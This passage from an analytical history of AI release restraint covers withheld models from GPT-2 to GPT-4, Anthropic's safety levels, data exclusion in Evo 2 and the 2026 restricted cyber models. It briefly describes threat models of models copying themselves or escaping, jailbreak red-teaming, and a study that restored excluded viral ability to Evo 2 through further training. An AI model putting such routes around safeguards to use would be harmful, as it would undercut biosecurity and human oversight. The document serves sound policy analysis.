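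| System | What the company kept back | Reason it gave | Reason others reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluribus (Facebook, July 2019) | The poker program | Risk to commercial poker | Cheating online |
| Megatron (NVIDIA, August 2019) | The largest model's weights | None known | Bad press |
| DialoGPT (Microsoft, November 2019) | Code for producing replies | Offensive or biased output | None known |
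| Meena (Google, January 2020) | The weights and a public demonstration | Safety and bias | None known |
| Turing-NLG (Microsoft, February 2020) | The weights | Early testing by a few academics | Risks of text generation |

The simplest case is Pluribus, a program that beat professionals at six-player poker. It needed only two ordinary processors to play, so a cheat could have run it at home. Its creators, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, wrote in *Science* that the risk of releasing the code outweighed the benefits because people play poker for money. They published an outline of the method instead. The threat was to the poker industry and its customers, and recognizing it required no theory about advanced AI.

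NVIDIA's behaviour is hard to explain as fear of misuse. Its researchers had trained a language model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as GPT-2, on 512 of the company's chips. They withheld the model but published the code for training it. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the students who had copied GPT-2, told Shevlane that with this code and enough money a high-school student could build such a model. A company worried about fake news would hardly have published code that made it easier to produce. NVIDIA sells the chips, so it gains when more people train large models.

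Cameron, the pseudonymous OpenAI employee who described the GPT-2 decision, told Shevlane that NVIDIA withheld the weights to avoid bad press after OpenAI's warnings. Robin, a colleague, suggested instead that NVIDIA had less to gain from releasing them. NVIDIA eventually offered a version with 345 million parameters, listed in its *Megatron-LM GPT2 345M*. OpenAI had released a GPT-2 of that size in May 2019, so NVIDIA's version could not have caused much controversy.

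Microsoft published the weights of DialoGPT, a chatbot trained on Reddit conversations, but left out the decoder, a small piece of code that turns the model's predictions into sentences. The researchers warned that the model might produce offensive replies or agree with unethical statements, and left users responsible for supplying a decoder. Replacements were easy to find, and one of the researchers linked to some, so the omission did more to protect Microsoft from blame than to protect people from harmful replies. Microsoft had faced such blame in 2016, when it withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day because users had taught it to post racist messages.

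Google gave a similar explanation for withholding Meena, another chatbot. Its researchers said that safety and bias were a key focus and that they might release the model in the coming months, after weighing the risks and benefits. Microsoft privately demonstrated the much larger Turing-NLG to a small group of academics "for initial testing and feedback". Cameron attributed this to concern about the risks of generating text.

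These reports of motive are weak evidence. Cameron, the source for both Megatron and Turing-NLG, worked for a competitor and had an interest in believing that OpenAI had changed how others behaved. Shevlane could not get interviews with the people who built the models.

### Did OpenAI make publication more embarrassing?

Cameron made a broader claim: "We've changed the press dynamics." Ten years earlier, a company could announce a new AI system and expect only praise. OpenAI had talked about the dangers so loudly and for so long, Cameron argued, that companies now had to reckon with them. The claim amounts to a causal chain:

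GPT-2 announcement → alarmed journalists → higher cost of publishing → withheld models

If this is right, the GPT-2 decision partly caused the corporate caution of 2019 and 2020. That caution would then be one way OpenAI's reasons spread, including any that came from Oxford, rather than an alternative explanation for release restraint.

The timing fits, since by August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had copied GPT-2, and none had yet published a full-sized version. Cameron was also in touch with Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, so OpenAI's worries could have reached other companies without press coverage.

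The reasons Microsoft and Google gave fit less well with the idea that they were following OpenAI. OpenAI had warned about deliberate misuse, while Microsoft and Google said they held back on DialoGPT and Meena because the chatbots themselves might say something offensive or biased. That worry dated back at least to Tay, and both companies might have had it even if OpenAI had never announced GPT-2.

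Large companies also published some models during the same period. In October 2019 Google released the weights of T5, a language model with 11 billion parameters, about seven times as many as GPT-2. People used T5 mainly for translating, summarising and answering questions, so it may have seemed unlikely to attract bad headlines. But Facebook published a chatbot, BlenderBot, with up to 9.4 billion parameters, in April 2020, three months after Google had kept Meena back. Facebook had more reason than most companies to worry about its reputation after the scandals over Russian propaganda and users' data, so corporate caution cannot by itself explain why it published its chatbot when Google didn't.

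OpenAI probably made it harder to justify publishing a general text generator, which would help explain why Megatron and Turing-NLG were withheld. But it did not create corporate caution, and there is little sign that it affected the decision to withhold Pluribus.

### GPT-3 and structured access

OpenAI gave GPT-3 a similar design to GPT-2 but made it more than 100 times larger. In early January 2020, according to Cameron, researchers set up an internal service that let any colleague send the model text and get a reply. They had noticed that they learned more about a model when more people in the company played with it. Colleagues soon saw that the model might be good enough to sell, though the researchers had not planned a product at first. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI the year before, and Cameron thought earning some money would be good for the relationship.

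Other staff tried to avoid attention. Cameron said that OpenAI delayed the GPT-3 paper by some months because of worries about AGI, even though it would be "really costly" if another laboratory published first. Staff then wrote what Cameron called "a really big, dull paper", full of graphs and analysis, with few of the sample texts that had made GPT-2 famous. They uploaded it in May 2020 and announced it on Twitter, without an OpenAI blog post.

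The paper's dull writing and delayed release were closer to Bostrom's advice than anything OpenAI did with GPT-2. In his terms, a dull paper reduces the attention hazard, and a delay postpones the idea hazard, which here was the discovery that making a model much larger gave it new abilities. A purely commercial laboratory might also delay a paper to keep its lead, but it would have little reason to make its achievement look dull just before selling it.

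OpenAI then began selling GPT-3, opening the service to selected outside customers in June. In July these customers started posting examples online, including working computer code. Shevlane found that tweets mentioning GPT-3 rose from almost none to about 900 every three hours around 20 July, nearly two months after the paper appeared. GPT-3 became one of the most hyped AI systems ever, largely because OpenAI wanted customers.

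Structured access means letting people use a model through a service that the developer controls, without giving them the weights. With GPT-2, OpenAI could only choose whether to release each version, but structured access to GPT-3 let it scan inputs and outputs, approve applications before they opened to the public, and cut off anyone who broke its rules. It could block a particular use while allowing the rest, and reverse that decision later. Academics could also test the model without OpenAI having to trust them to keep the weights safe.

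This kind of control works only if people cannot get an equally good model elsewhere. GPT-3 took over 100 times as much computation to train as GPT-2. Shevlane puts the cost of replicating GPT-2 at $25,000 to $50,000. A hundred times that would be $2.5 million to $5 million, more than students with donated computing could afford. In February 2022, about two years after OpenAI trained GPT-3, no equivalent was openly available yet.

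A business also has reason to withhold its model and identify its users, because customers will not pay for a model they can download free and the company must know whom to bill. In June 2020, OpenAI explained that it was selling access instead of publishing the weights first to pay for its research, second because most people would have difficulty running so large a model, and third so that it could respond to misuse. Either the money or the fear of misuse would probably have been enough reason to keep the weights. Shevlane does not claim that OpenAI planned the service as a way to prevent misuse, and allows that the protection may have been a bonus.

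Reputational and commercial motives conflict when a company turns away paying customers. In 2021, The Register reported, OpenAI cut off Jason Rohrer, a game designer who sold conversations with GPT-3 chatbots, after he refused to add the filters and monitoring it required. OpenAI lost a little revenue, and it may have been protecting its reputation as well as Rohrer's users. OpenAI had licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft in September 2020, which gave its most important investor deeper access than researchers who wanted to study the model's dangers.

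FHI's role here is hard to establish. People from Oxford suggested such a service before OpenAI adopted it, and they named it afterwards, but no known document shows that they caused the adoption. The 2018 report on malicious use had raised the idea, and its lead author had since moved to OpenAI, but Cameron traced the service to an internal convenience. The name came from a 2022 paper by Shevlane.

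Some people who worried about advanced AI thought GPT-3 had made matters worse. Connor Leahy, who had kept his copy of GPT-2 private in 2019, told Shevlane that researchers used to think it silly just to make models bigger, and that GPT-3 had destroyed this useful prejudice. He called it potentially "one of the most dangerous things anyone has done". If he was right, OpenAI withheld the weights but revealed something more dangerous, which was that making models bigger worked.

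### Two chatbots kept back in 2022

Google announced LaMDA, a successor to Meena, in May 2021 but did not let the public use it. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that two of the engineers behind Google's chatbots had pressed for a release and that executives had refused, at least once because the program did not meet the company's safety and fairness standards. Both engineers left to start a chatbot company. In August 2022 Google let small groups try a limited version.

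OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. CNBC reported that when Google's staff asked whether the company had missed its chance, Jeff Dean, the head of its AI research, answered that Google had more reputation to lose and was moving "more conservatively than a small startup". Neven had said nearly the same thing about face recognition eleven years earlier. Even so, Google announced a chatbot based on LaMDA in February 2023. An advertisement showed the chatbot making a mistake about a telescope, which helped to reduce the value of Google's parent company by about $100 billion in a day. Google opened the chatbot to the public in March.

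LaMDA's faults had not disappeared in three months, but ChatGPT had made waiting riskier for Google's business. A company that withholds a model to protect its business will release it when withholding it becomes the greater threat. Google did this with LaMDA, and both the delay and the release can be explained without any influence from Oxford. In face search, PimEyes and Clearview were too small to threaten Google, which may be why it could keep waiting.

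Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, also had an unreleased chatbot in the summer of 2022. In a March 2023 statement of its views on safety, it said it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company did not want to speed up progress in AI, and it released Claude once the gap between it and publicly available systems had narrowed.

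Holding Claude back put Bostrom's argument about racing into practice, and it probably lost Anthropic a large commercial advantage, since ChatGPT took the market that Claude might have entered first. Anthropic wrote its explanation afterwards, and it reflects well on the company. Anthropic was also small and may not have been ready to serve millions of users. Protecting its brand is a less convincing motive than it was at Google, because Anthropic had hardly any brand to damage.

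Google and Anthropic released their chatbots to the public within about a week of each other, but they had waited for different reasons.

### Silence about GPT-4

On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 to paying customers and published "GPT-4 Technical Report", which runs to about 100 pages. The report describes how well the model did on examinations and how testers had tried to misuse it. It does not disclose the model's size, design, training data, computing or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models.

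OpenAI withheld information about GPT-4 but let anyone with a subscription use the model. With GPT-2 in 2019, it had instead published a paper on the method and withheld the model.

The 2018 report had warned against citing misuse to hide a competitive motive, and OpenAI at least named both reasons. The next day Sutskever, still its chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition, though he expected that to change. He also said that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research openly in the past. His account was damaging to a company named for openness, so it deserves more weight than OpenAI's even-handed wording. The Verge also suggested that OpenAI might want to avoid lawsuits over copyrighted training data, a motive the company had not given.

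In 2016, Sutskever had proposed that OpenAI share less for the sake of safety. It was now doing so, but he said the main reason was competition.

Some concern about racing remained. In an appendix on safety, OpenAI said it had asked expert forecasters how the launch might speed up competition between laboratories. They predicted that delaying another six months and publicizing the launch more quietly would both reduce the effect. OpenAI said this concern was one reason it had spent eight months on safety work before the launch, but it did not wait the additional six months.

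### Google DeepMind's rules of 2025

Companies can stop their researchers from publishing, which universities rarely do. In 2020, for example, Google's reviewers asked the researcher Timnit Gebru to hold back a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said the paper fell short of its academic standards, but many outsiders suspected that it wanted to suppress criticism. Gebru left the company, which said she had resigned, though she said she had been fired.

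In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, based on interviews with seven current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. Papers on generative AI that the company considered "strategic" had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One of the researchers interviewed said he could not imagine the company giving away the Transformer now. Google researchers published that design in 2017, and GPT-2 and its successors are built on it.

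Google reportedly held back research to avoid helping competitors, and some staff said it had blocked results that made its Gemini models look bad. One researcher said it had also stopped a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT for fear of seeming to retaliate against OpenAI. A person close to the company denied that it blocked security research and said its responsible disclosure policy let other companies fix a flaw before DeepMind published it.

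Google's six-month embargo on publication gives it a lead over its competitors. The rule came from the product side of the business, though a historian who knew only the length of the embargo might easily credit computer security. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure also sets a fixed delay before publication, but it does so to allow time for writing a patch.

The timing of DeepMind's secrecy is also hard to explain by Oxford's influence. The company had been in contact with FHI for years, so if that contact had been the main cause, DeepMind should have tightened its rules years earlier. According to the Financial Times, it tightened them after ChatGPT had put Google under pressure.

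### Developers who published anyway

Competition can also make a company more open. In July 2023, Meta (formerly Facebook) let almost anyone download Llama 2, but the licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. Mark Zuckerberg explained a year later that Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, so giving them away did not hurt its revenue. The same reasoning applies to NVIDIA's decision to publish the Megatron code.

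OpenAI, which sold access to its models, published the weights of two language models in August 2025, its first since GPT-2. Competition gave it a reason to publish. In January, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open model, Sam Altman had said that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about openness. He later postponed the release for more safety tests because OpenAI feared misuse. The company retrained the larger model as an attacker might, and judged that even this version was not dangerous enough to withhold.

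If commercial interest can explain both GPT-4's secrecy and these open models, it could explain any release decision. A testable version has to start from what each company sells. That version fits NVIDIA, Meta and Google well, but it fits poorly with GPT-2's nine-month release, the deliberately dull GPT-3 paper and the delay in releasing Claude. People who were worried about where AI was heading made all three decisions, and in each case the commercial interest was either weak or favoured the opposite choice.

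Such worries do not always lead to restraint. In 2020 Leahy, who still feared advanced AI, helped found EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that set out to build open models comparable to GPT-3. He argued in 2021 that rich companies could already train such models, and that safety researchers without rich employers needed one whose internals they could study.

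## Biosecurity practice inside AI: safety levels and restricted biology models

Since 2025, Anthropic has used filters that stop its chatbot from answering some questions about viruses, even though they cost money to run and annoy paying biologists. Some scientists who build AI models for biology and chemistry have left data out of the models or withheld results. Anthropic and these scientists all feared that someone would use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon. Several of them took their methods from biology, a field OpenAI had only mentioned when it announced GPT-2. Some had no obvious connection with Oxford, so their decisions come close to a test of whether restraint appears without FHI.

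### Laboratory levels and AI levels

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, voluntary rules for what it had to do before training or releasing more dangerous models. It modelled its AI safety levels "loosely" on biosafety levels, the four grades of precaution that American laboratories use for dangerous organisms (Anthropic, 2023).

| Level | Biosafety level of a laboratory | AI safety level in the 2023 policy |
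|---|---|---|
| 1 | Organisms that rarely make healthy adults ill; staff work at an open bench | Models that obviously cannot cause a catastrophe, such as a language model from 2018; no precautions |
| 2 | Organisms that cause moderate disease, such as salmonella; restricted access, and cabinets that catch droplets | Models with early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to be useful; protection against opportunistic thieves, and training to refuse harmful requests |
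| 3 | Organisms that cause serious disease through the air, such as tuberculosis; double doors, and air that flows inwards | Models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show some ability to act alone; protection against criminal groups, and testing by experts who try to defeat the safeguards |
| 4 | Deadly organisms that often have no vaccine or treatment, such as Marburg virus; sealed cabinets or full-body suits | Undefined until Anthropic was about to build a level 3 model |

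Biosafety levels set out how staff should contain an organism and don't cover what they may publish. Fouchier and Kawaoka both made their H5N1 viruses under enhanced level 3 containment, but this did not help anyone decide whether journals should print their methods. The levels belong to the tradition of the 1975 Asilomar meeting rather than the later argument about dangerous papers. Anthropic's use of them is therefore poor evidence that the H5N1 dispute led to release restraint in AI.

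The comparison with biosafety fits model weights best, because nobody can recall stolen weights or an escaped virus. Anthropic used "containment" for its measures against theft and against models escaping during internal use. The comparison fits public release poorly, because a biosafety level 4 laboratory does not give the public access to its viruses. Anthropic needed separate "deployment" measures for release, and took many of them from computer security. At AI Safety Level 3, these included red teaming, a process for reporting vulnerabilities, and a time limit for responding to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards).

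Anthropic also acknowledged that the highest biosafety levels cover existing pathogens, whereas the higher AI levels were for systems nobody had built. The company therefore could not yet say what precautions those systems would need.

The policy defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened without it. A model belonged at level 3 if it made a deliberate catastrophe substantially more likely than search engines and textbooks already did. It also belonged there if it completed half of a set of tasks that tested whether it could copy itself and keep running without human help. When assessing a model, Anthropic had to count abilities that someone could add for less than 1 per cent of the original training cost.

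Anthropic promised to secure the weights before training such a model, and to release it only if expert testers found no risk of catastrophe. If its precautions fell behind, it would pause training or delay the release. Unlike OpenAI with GPT-2, Anthropic committed itself before training, which is closer to American biosecurity practice since 2012.

This policy would have required no precautions for GPT-2, since OpenAI trained it in 2018 and Anthropic gave a 2018 language model as an example of level 1. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had helped write the GPT-2 announcement. The policy doesn't imply that he had changed his mind about GPT-2, because the levels don't cover lesser harms such as spam and fake news.

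### Claude Opus 4 and the third level

Anthropic first applied level 3 on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. In a test described in the model's system card, people planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high with the model's help as with the internet alone. Anthropic had still not determined whether the model needed the stricter protections. It later called applying them a precaution, because the model's results on such tests had become too good for the company to rule out the danger.

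Both an FHI researcher and a laboratory safety officer would have approved of acting before the evidence was conclusive. Safety officers handle an unfamiliar organism at a higher biosafety level until someone has identified it. The precaution is therefore about equally likely whether the influence was FHI or laboratory biosafety.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the protections are meant to make models harder to use for catastrophic harm and their weights harder to steal. To limit harmful use, Anthropic ran additional programs that checked users' requests and the model's answers and blocked a narrow range of material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Level 3 restricted what customers could do with Claude, but anyone could become a customer from the day the model was released. The company already kept the weights private, and would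 have done so for commercial reasons anyway.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version in force that day, was eight days old. It had relaxed the security standard for level 3, which no longer required protection against sophisticated employees stealing the weights. The company argued that few employees could steal them, and that biological misuse was more likely to come from many users with a working jailbreak than from one stolen copy. That is a reasonable account of the risk, but Anthropic wrote its own standard and then decided whether it had met it. A laboratory that falls short of biosafety level 3 cannot redefine the level, because federal health agencies write the standard.

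The promise seems to have affected what the company did. Holden Karnofsky, who advised Anthropic on the policy and later joined its staff, believes the company would not have made its filters so hard to evade without a public commitment to do so. Many departments had to cooperate, and the policy gave them a common goal. Karnofsky has a stake in the policy's reputation, but he is unsure whether the filters deserved so much effort. Nine months after the activation, and despite a randomised trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

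### What remained of the levels in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026 and revised it four times by July. The company now uses the levels mainly as names for protections already in use. It promises to maintain or improve its level 3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, and to let some trusted users past the filters. It no longer lists controls in advance for more dangerous abilities, an approach it found "overly rigid". Instead, it describes what a developer should be able to argue convincingly, for example that no small team is significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model.

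An earlier revision, in October 2024, had brought the scheme closer to biosafety practice. In 2023 Anthropic had applied its levels to both models and precautions. Biologists use separate scales, risk groups for organisms and biosafety levels for laboratories, and since the revision Anthropic has applied its levels only to precautions.

The larger change in 2026 was in how Anthropic took competitors into account. In 2023 it had refused to judge its models' danger relative to that of other companies' models, reasoning that a catastrophic risk was unacceptable even if others posed one too. By 2026 it argued that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It therefore separated what it would do regardless of competitors from what it recommended for the whole industry.

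Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations. If it has built or is about to build a highly capable model and is clearly ahead of everyone else, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level can make such a case, it will wait until its own protections are as good as theirs. Otherwise it says only that it would strongly consider a pause, though it did delay training a model in November.

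Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had never regarded a large voluntary pause as a main aim of such policies. He wanted them to make companies work harder on precautions and to give governments something to build on. But Anthropic had put its commitment to pause in bold type in the 2023 policy, so readers could easily have thought a pause was a main aim.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that being honest about such constraints is better than keeping commitments the company would not follow in practice. It credits Anthropic with publishing the first policy of this kind and counts 11 other companies that have adopted similar ones. Laws in California, New York and the European Union have also drawn on these policies. By 2026 many developers therefore accepted that they should test for dangerous abilities before a release, but there was much less agreement on how long they should wait if the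 tests went badly.

Anthropic was still testing its biological filters that autumn. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company built an automated system to search for jailbreaks and compared it with bug bounties run between April and September. In October the company concluded that the system had met its goal of doing at least as well as all the bounty hunters combined. Anthropic took its scale of safety levels and its main example of a danger from biology, but it tested its defences much as a software firm would.

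### The people behind the policy

Anthropic credited the general idea to Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a group that tested models for dangerous abilities and later became METR. Christiano had run a team at OpenAI that worked on aligning language models. In an interview, Filan (2021) introduced him as a research associate of Oxford's FHI and a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder.

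Open Philanthropy was FHI's most important funder. Sandberg reports that it gave the institute £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, and that the 2018 money included the largest donation the Faculty of Philosophy had received up to then. Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, helped ARC Evals develop the idea of scaling policies in 2023. Anthropic's board had to consult an independent trust before changing its scaling policy, and the first five trustees included Christiano and Jason Matheny, who had once worked at FHI.

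These ties easily pass a hoop test, because the people who developed the idea certainly knew FHI's work. But the ties connect the policy to a community of researchers and donors in Oxford and California, and do not show that the idea came from Oxford. A research associate does not have to work at the institute or live nearby, and FHI had been unable to hire since 2020. Bostrom's papers on publication also contain no scheme of levels that trigger precautions.

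Ideas from biology could have reached the policy without Oxford. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls that he began his career as a biologist, so he would have known about biosafety levels long before he attended the Oxford workshop in 2017. Anthropic also consulted biosecurity specialists about which abilities to test for, as we would expect if the policy drew on biology.

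The wider community probably explains why the policy came so early and why it covered models that might copy themselves, a danger with no precedent in security or commerce. Biology better explains the form of the scale and why weapons were the first concern. A company with no links to FHI might have written a similar policy once its models began to help with pathogens, but it would have had less reason to in 2023, when Anthropic judged that its own model did not yet pose a significant risk of catastrophe.

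### Toxic molecules in a drug company's files

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, uses AI to look for new medicines. Its software normally avoids molecules likely to be poisonous. In 2021 a Swiss government laboratory that works on protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons invited the company to speak at a conference about the misuse of new technology. To prepare, the researchers set the software to look for poisonous molecules instead.

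In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins reported that in less than six hours the software proposed about 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. Some were known chemical weapons, and others were new molecules predicted to be more toxic than known nerve agents. The researchers made none of them, so nobody knows how many would be as toxic as predicted or how hard they would be to produce.

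The chemists published the experiment but not the new molecules. For future models, they suggested offering access through a programming interface and sharing code and data on request. OpenAI had been offering GPT-3 through such an interface since 2020. If the chemists had that example in mind, the influence ran from AI to the life sciences, opposite to the direction in the biological explanation.

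The company's researchers admitted that in decades of work they had never considered the possibility of misuse, because they worked with computers and not with dangerous substances. The admission is credible because it does not flatter them. It also rules out the idea that they had absorbed a general caution about information, from Oxford or anywhere else, before the invitation.

Their co-author Lentzos studied biological weapons at King's College London, and another co-author, Invernizzi, worked at the Swiss laboratory. Neither they nor the company's researchers had any known connection with FHI. The caution came from people who worked on arms control, a profession much older than FHI. Like Google's decision on face recognition, this case shows that people can withhold AI results for fear of misuse without FHI's involvement.

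This restraint was limited, however. Urbina and colleagues withheld the details but reported publicly that the method worked, because they wanted to warn other chemists. In Bostrom's terms, they avoided a data hazard but accepted an idea hazard and an attention hazard. Someone persuaded by *Information Hazards* might have told the authorities and published nothing.

### The viruses missing from Evo 2

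Evo 2 is a model of DNA that the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, released in February 2025 with partners including Stanford University and NVIDIA. It learned from about nine trillion letters of genetic code by predicting what comes next, much as GPT-2 learned from web pages. Scientists can use it to judge whether a mutation is harmful or to propose new sequences.

The developers left out all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, animals and plants, but kept those that infect bacteria. As they intended, the model did badly in tests on the excluded viruses. They then published nearly everything, including the weights, the training code and the data.

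Arc thus restricted the training data and withheld almost nothing afterwards, the reverse of what OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Evo 2 fits the biological explanation best of all the cases so far.

Arc credited Tina Hernandez-Boussard, a professor of medicine at Stanford, and her laboratory with helping to make the release responsible. The scientists who led the project had backgrounds in biology and computing, and none is known to have worked at FHI. One author, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, had a link to the earlier history of release restraint, as he was among the recipients of Sutskever's 2016 email about openness. He worked on Evo 2 while on leave from OpenAI. There is no evidence that he proposed the exclusion, which the developers of the first Evo model had already made without him.

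In 2024 EvolutionaryScale also removed viral sequences from the training data of the downloadable version of ESM3, its protein model. It offered larger versions only through its own service, which also gave customers a reason to pay. But the research group Epoch AI examined about 375 biological models and found that only 3 per cent had any safeguards. If the people who build these models have a publication norm, it is still to publish everything.

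### Do the exclusions hold?

Leaving out data is a weak barrier when both the data and the model's weights are public. The genomes left out of Evo 2 are in databases that any biologist can use. Training the largest version took more than 2,000 of NVIDIA's advanced chips, but training a finished model further on new data takes far less computing.

In November 2025 James Black, Jaspreet Pannu and colleagues reported that they had restored much of the missing ability to a smaller version of Evo 2 by training it further on viruses that infect people. The model improved even on viruses that were absent from the new data. Hernandez-Boussard, a co-author, had helped with the original safeguards. The regained ability was modest, and predicting a sequence is much easier than making a working virus. But the study shows that the exclusion protects mainly against people who would not bother to retrain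 the model.

The result for language models is more encouraging. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers from EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute removed text related to biological threats before training models with about seven billion parameters. The models did as well as others on unrelated subjects, and they resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of further training. Earlier safeguards had failed much sooner. However, the models could still use the missing information if a user included it in the request.

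The two studies measured different abilities, so they do not contradict each other. A language model needs many separate facts to give useful advice, while a DNA model can apply patterns learned from one kind of organism to another. This may be why the exclusion from Evo 2 was easier to reverse, although neither study tested this.

Excluding data on human viruses also makes a model less useful to people who develop vaccines. Anthropic's arrangement avoids some of this loss, because a company that hosts its model can exempt a vetted scientist from its filters. Arc could not do the same because anyone can download its model's weights.

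### Microsoft and the screening of DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order use screening programs to check whether a customer has ordered part of a dangerous organism or toxin. In October 2023, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and others at Microsoft began to test whether AI could defeat these checks. They used protein-design tools to produce more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 proteins of concern, and found that the programs missed many of them. The team worked only on computers and made none of the proteins.

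Microsoft treated the discovery as a software flaw. It told the people who maintained the screening programs, worked with them on improvements, and compared its approach to that of computer emergency response teams, which began with CERT. A small number of vendors could fix the problem, which was not true of GPT-2. A first account appeared in December 2024, and *Science* published the full study in October 2025. After the improvements, the programs still missed about 3 per cent of the versions most likely to work.

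Microsoft waited more than a year to publish, compared with the 90 days Project Zero would have allowed, and even then it withheld the sensitive data and some of the code. It gave these to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva. Scientists who want the material must apply to IBBIS, which checks who they are and why they need it. The more hazardous files are harder to obtain. Microsoft also gave IBBIS money to keep the system running.

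American biosecurity advisers had wanted a system like this for the H5N1 papers, and *Science* accepted one 13 years later. The Microsoft team based the private repair on computer security practice and the controlled sharing afterwards on what biologists had long wanted.

When Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, described the arrangement with IBBIS, he called the withheld material an "information hazard", a term that came from Bostrom at FHI. FHI had no other obvious part in the arrangement. Horvitz had been thinking about the dangers of AI independently for years, and in 2009, five years before *Superintelligence*, he convened a meeting of AI researchers at Asilomar to discuss the field's long-term future.

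IBBIS has a closer connection to FHI. Its first executive director, Piers Millett, was a senior research fellow at FHI when NTI, the American charity that set up IBBIS, announced his appointment. According to Sandberg, he and Millett both worked on the institute's 2019 paper on information hazards in biotechnology. Millett had therefore studied at FHI how to handle the kind of material that IBBIS came to guard for Microsoft.

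IBBIS opened in early 2024, after the Microsoft project had begun, so it was probably not the reason for the project's initial secrecy. Computer security practice explains the secrecy well enough. Millett's experience is more relevant to the tiered access, although no public document shows how much of the design was his. Before he came to Oxford, he had been acting head of the small unit that supports the international treaty banning biological weapons. If he did shape the arrangement, he may have drawn on what he learned from diplomats as well as what he learned at FHI.

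## The restricted cyber-capable models of 2026

When Microsoft's researchers found that AI could defeat the screening of DNA orders, they had only a few software makers to warn. But in April 2026 Anthropic had a model that could find serious flaws in almost any program, and it gave the model only to selected cybersecurity defenders. Over the next eight months OpenAI, Google and the US government restricted other models, mostly because they could help hackers.

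| Announced | Model | Who had access | For how long | Stated grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 11 partners and over 40 other organisations, with about 150 more from June | No end date | Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws |
| 12 June | Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic, under a government order) | No customers at first | Until 26 June for some American users of Mythos 5, and 1 July for Fable 5 | National security |
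| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | About 20 customers | "Coming weeks" | The government's request |
| 1 September | Astra's advanced hacking abilities (OpenAI) | A small group of testers, including the US government | No end date | "Critical" ability under OpenAI's own rules |
| 30 September | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | A restricted group | "For now" | Safety concerns |
| 30 November | New frontier models (Anthropic) | No general release | Six weeks for the latest model, possibly longer; otherwise until filters against misuse improve | Filters below the standard needed |

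### Giving Mythos to defenders

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic feared the model would make large-scale cyberattacks more likely that year.

Anthropic's partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, were to find and repair flaws in their own systems. Anthropic promised up to $100 million worth of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public, but hoped to release models of similar ability once it had filters that could block their most dangerous answers.

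Anthropic handled the flaws through ordinary coordinated disclosure and published details only of those already repaired. For many of the others, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. Anthropic can later prove what it knew in April by releasing the document, which anyone can check against the code.

The plan for the model followed a similar sequence, in which defenders would get it first and have time to repair their software, and the public would get something comparable later. The comparison with disclosure is much stronger here than it was for GPT-2, where no software patch could protect readers from fake news, because the harm now comes from flaws that a known group of people can fix. Mozilla, for example, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview.

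### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

The volunteers who maintain much of the world's open-source software could not keep up. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May reports that the model had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and flagged 6,202 flaws it rated serious. Security firms and Anthropic's staff had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real, including 1,094 that were serious. If the same proportion holds for the rest, the scan found nearly 3,900 serious flaws.

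Anthropic estimated that by then it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had repaired 75. Some of the delay was normal, because the company gives maintainers 90 days and many reports were recent. But several maintainers said they were badly overstretched, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

Google's Project Zero used its disclosure deadline to hurry vendors that could fix a flaw but preferred to wait. A deadline is much less useful when the vendor is a volunteer with a long queue of reports. Coordinated disclosure developed when few people had the skill to find flaws, which kept the number of reports manageable. With Mythos, the main shortage became the time of people who can check reports and write patches.

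### No deadline for the model

Anthropic set no deadline for releasing the model, although each flaw had a 90-day disclosure deadline. It promised a public report on the project within 90 days. It said wider access would depend on better safeguards, and it would judge those safeguards itself.

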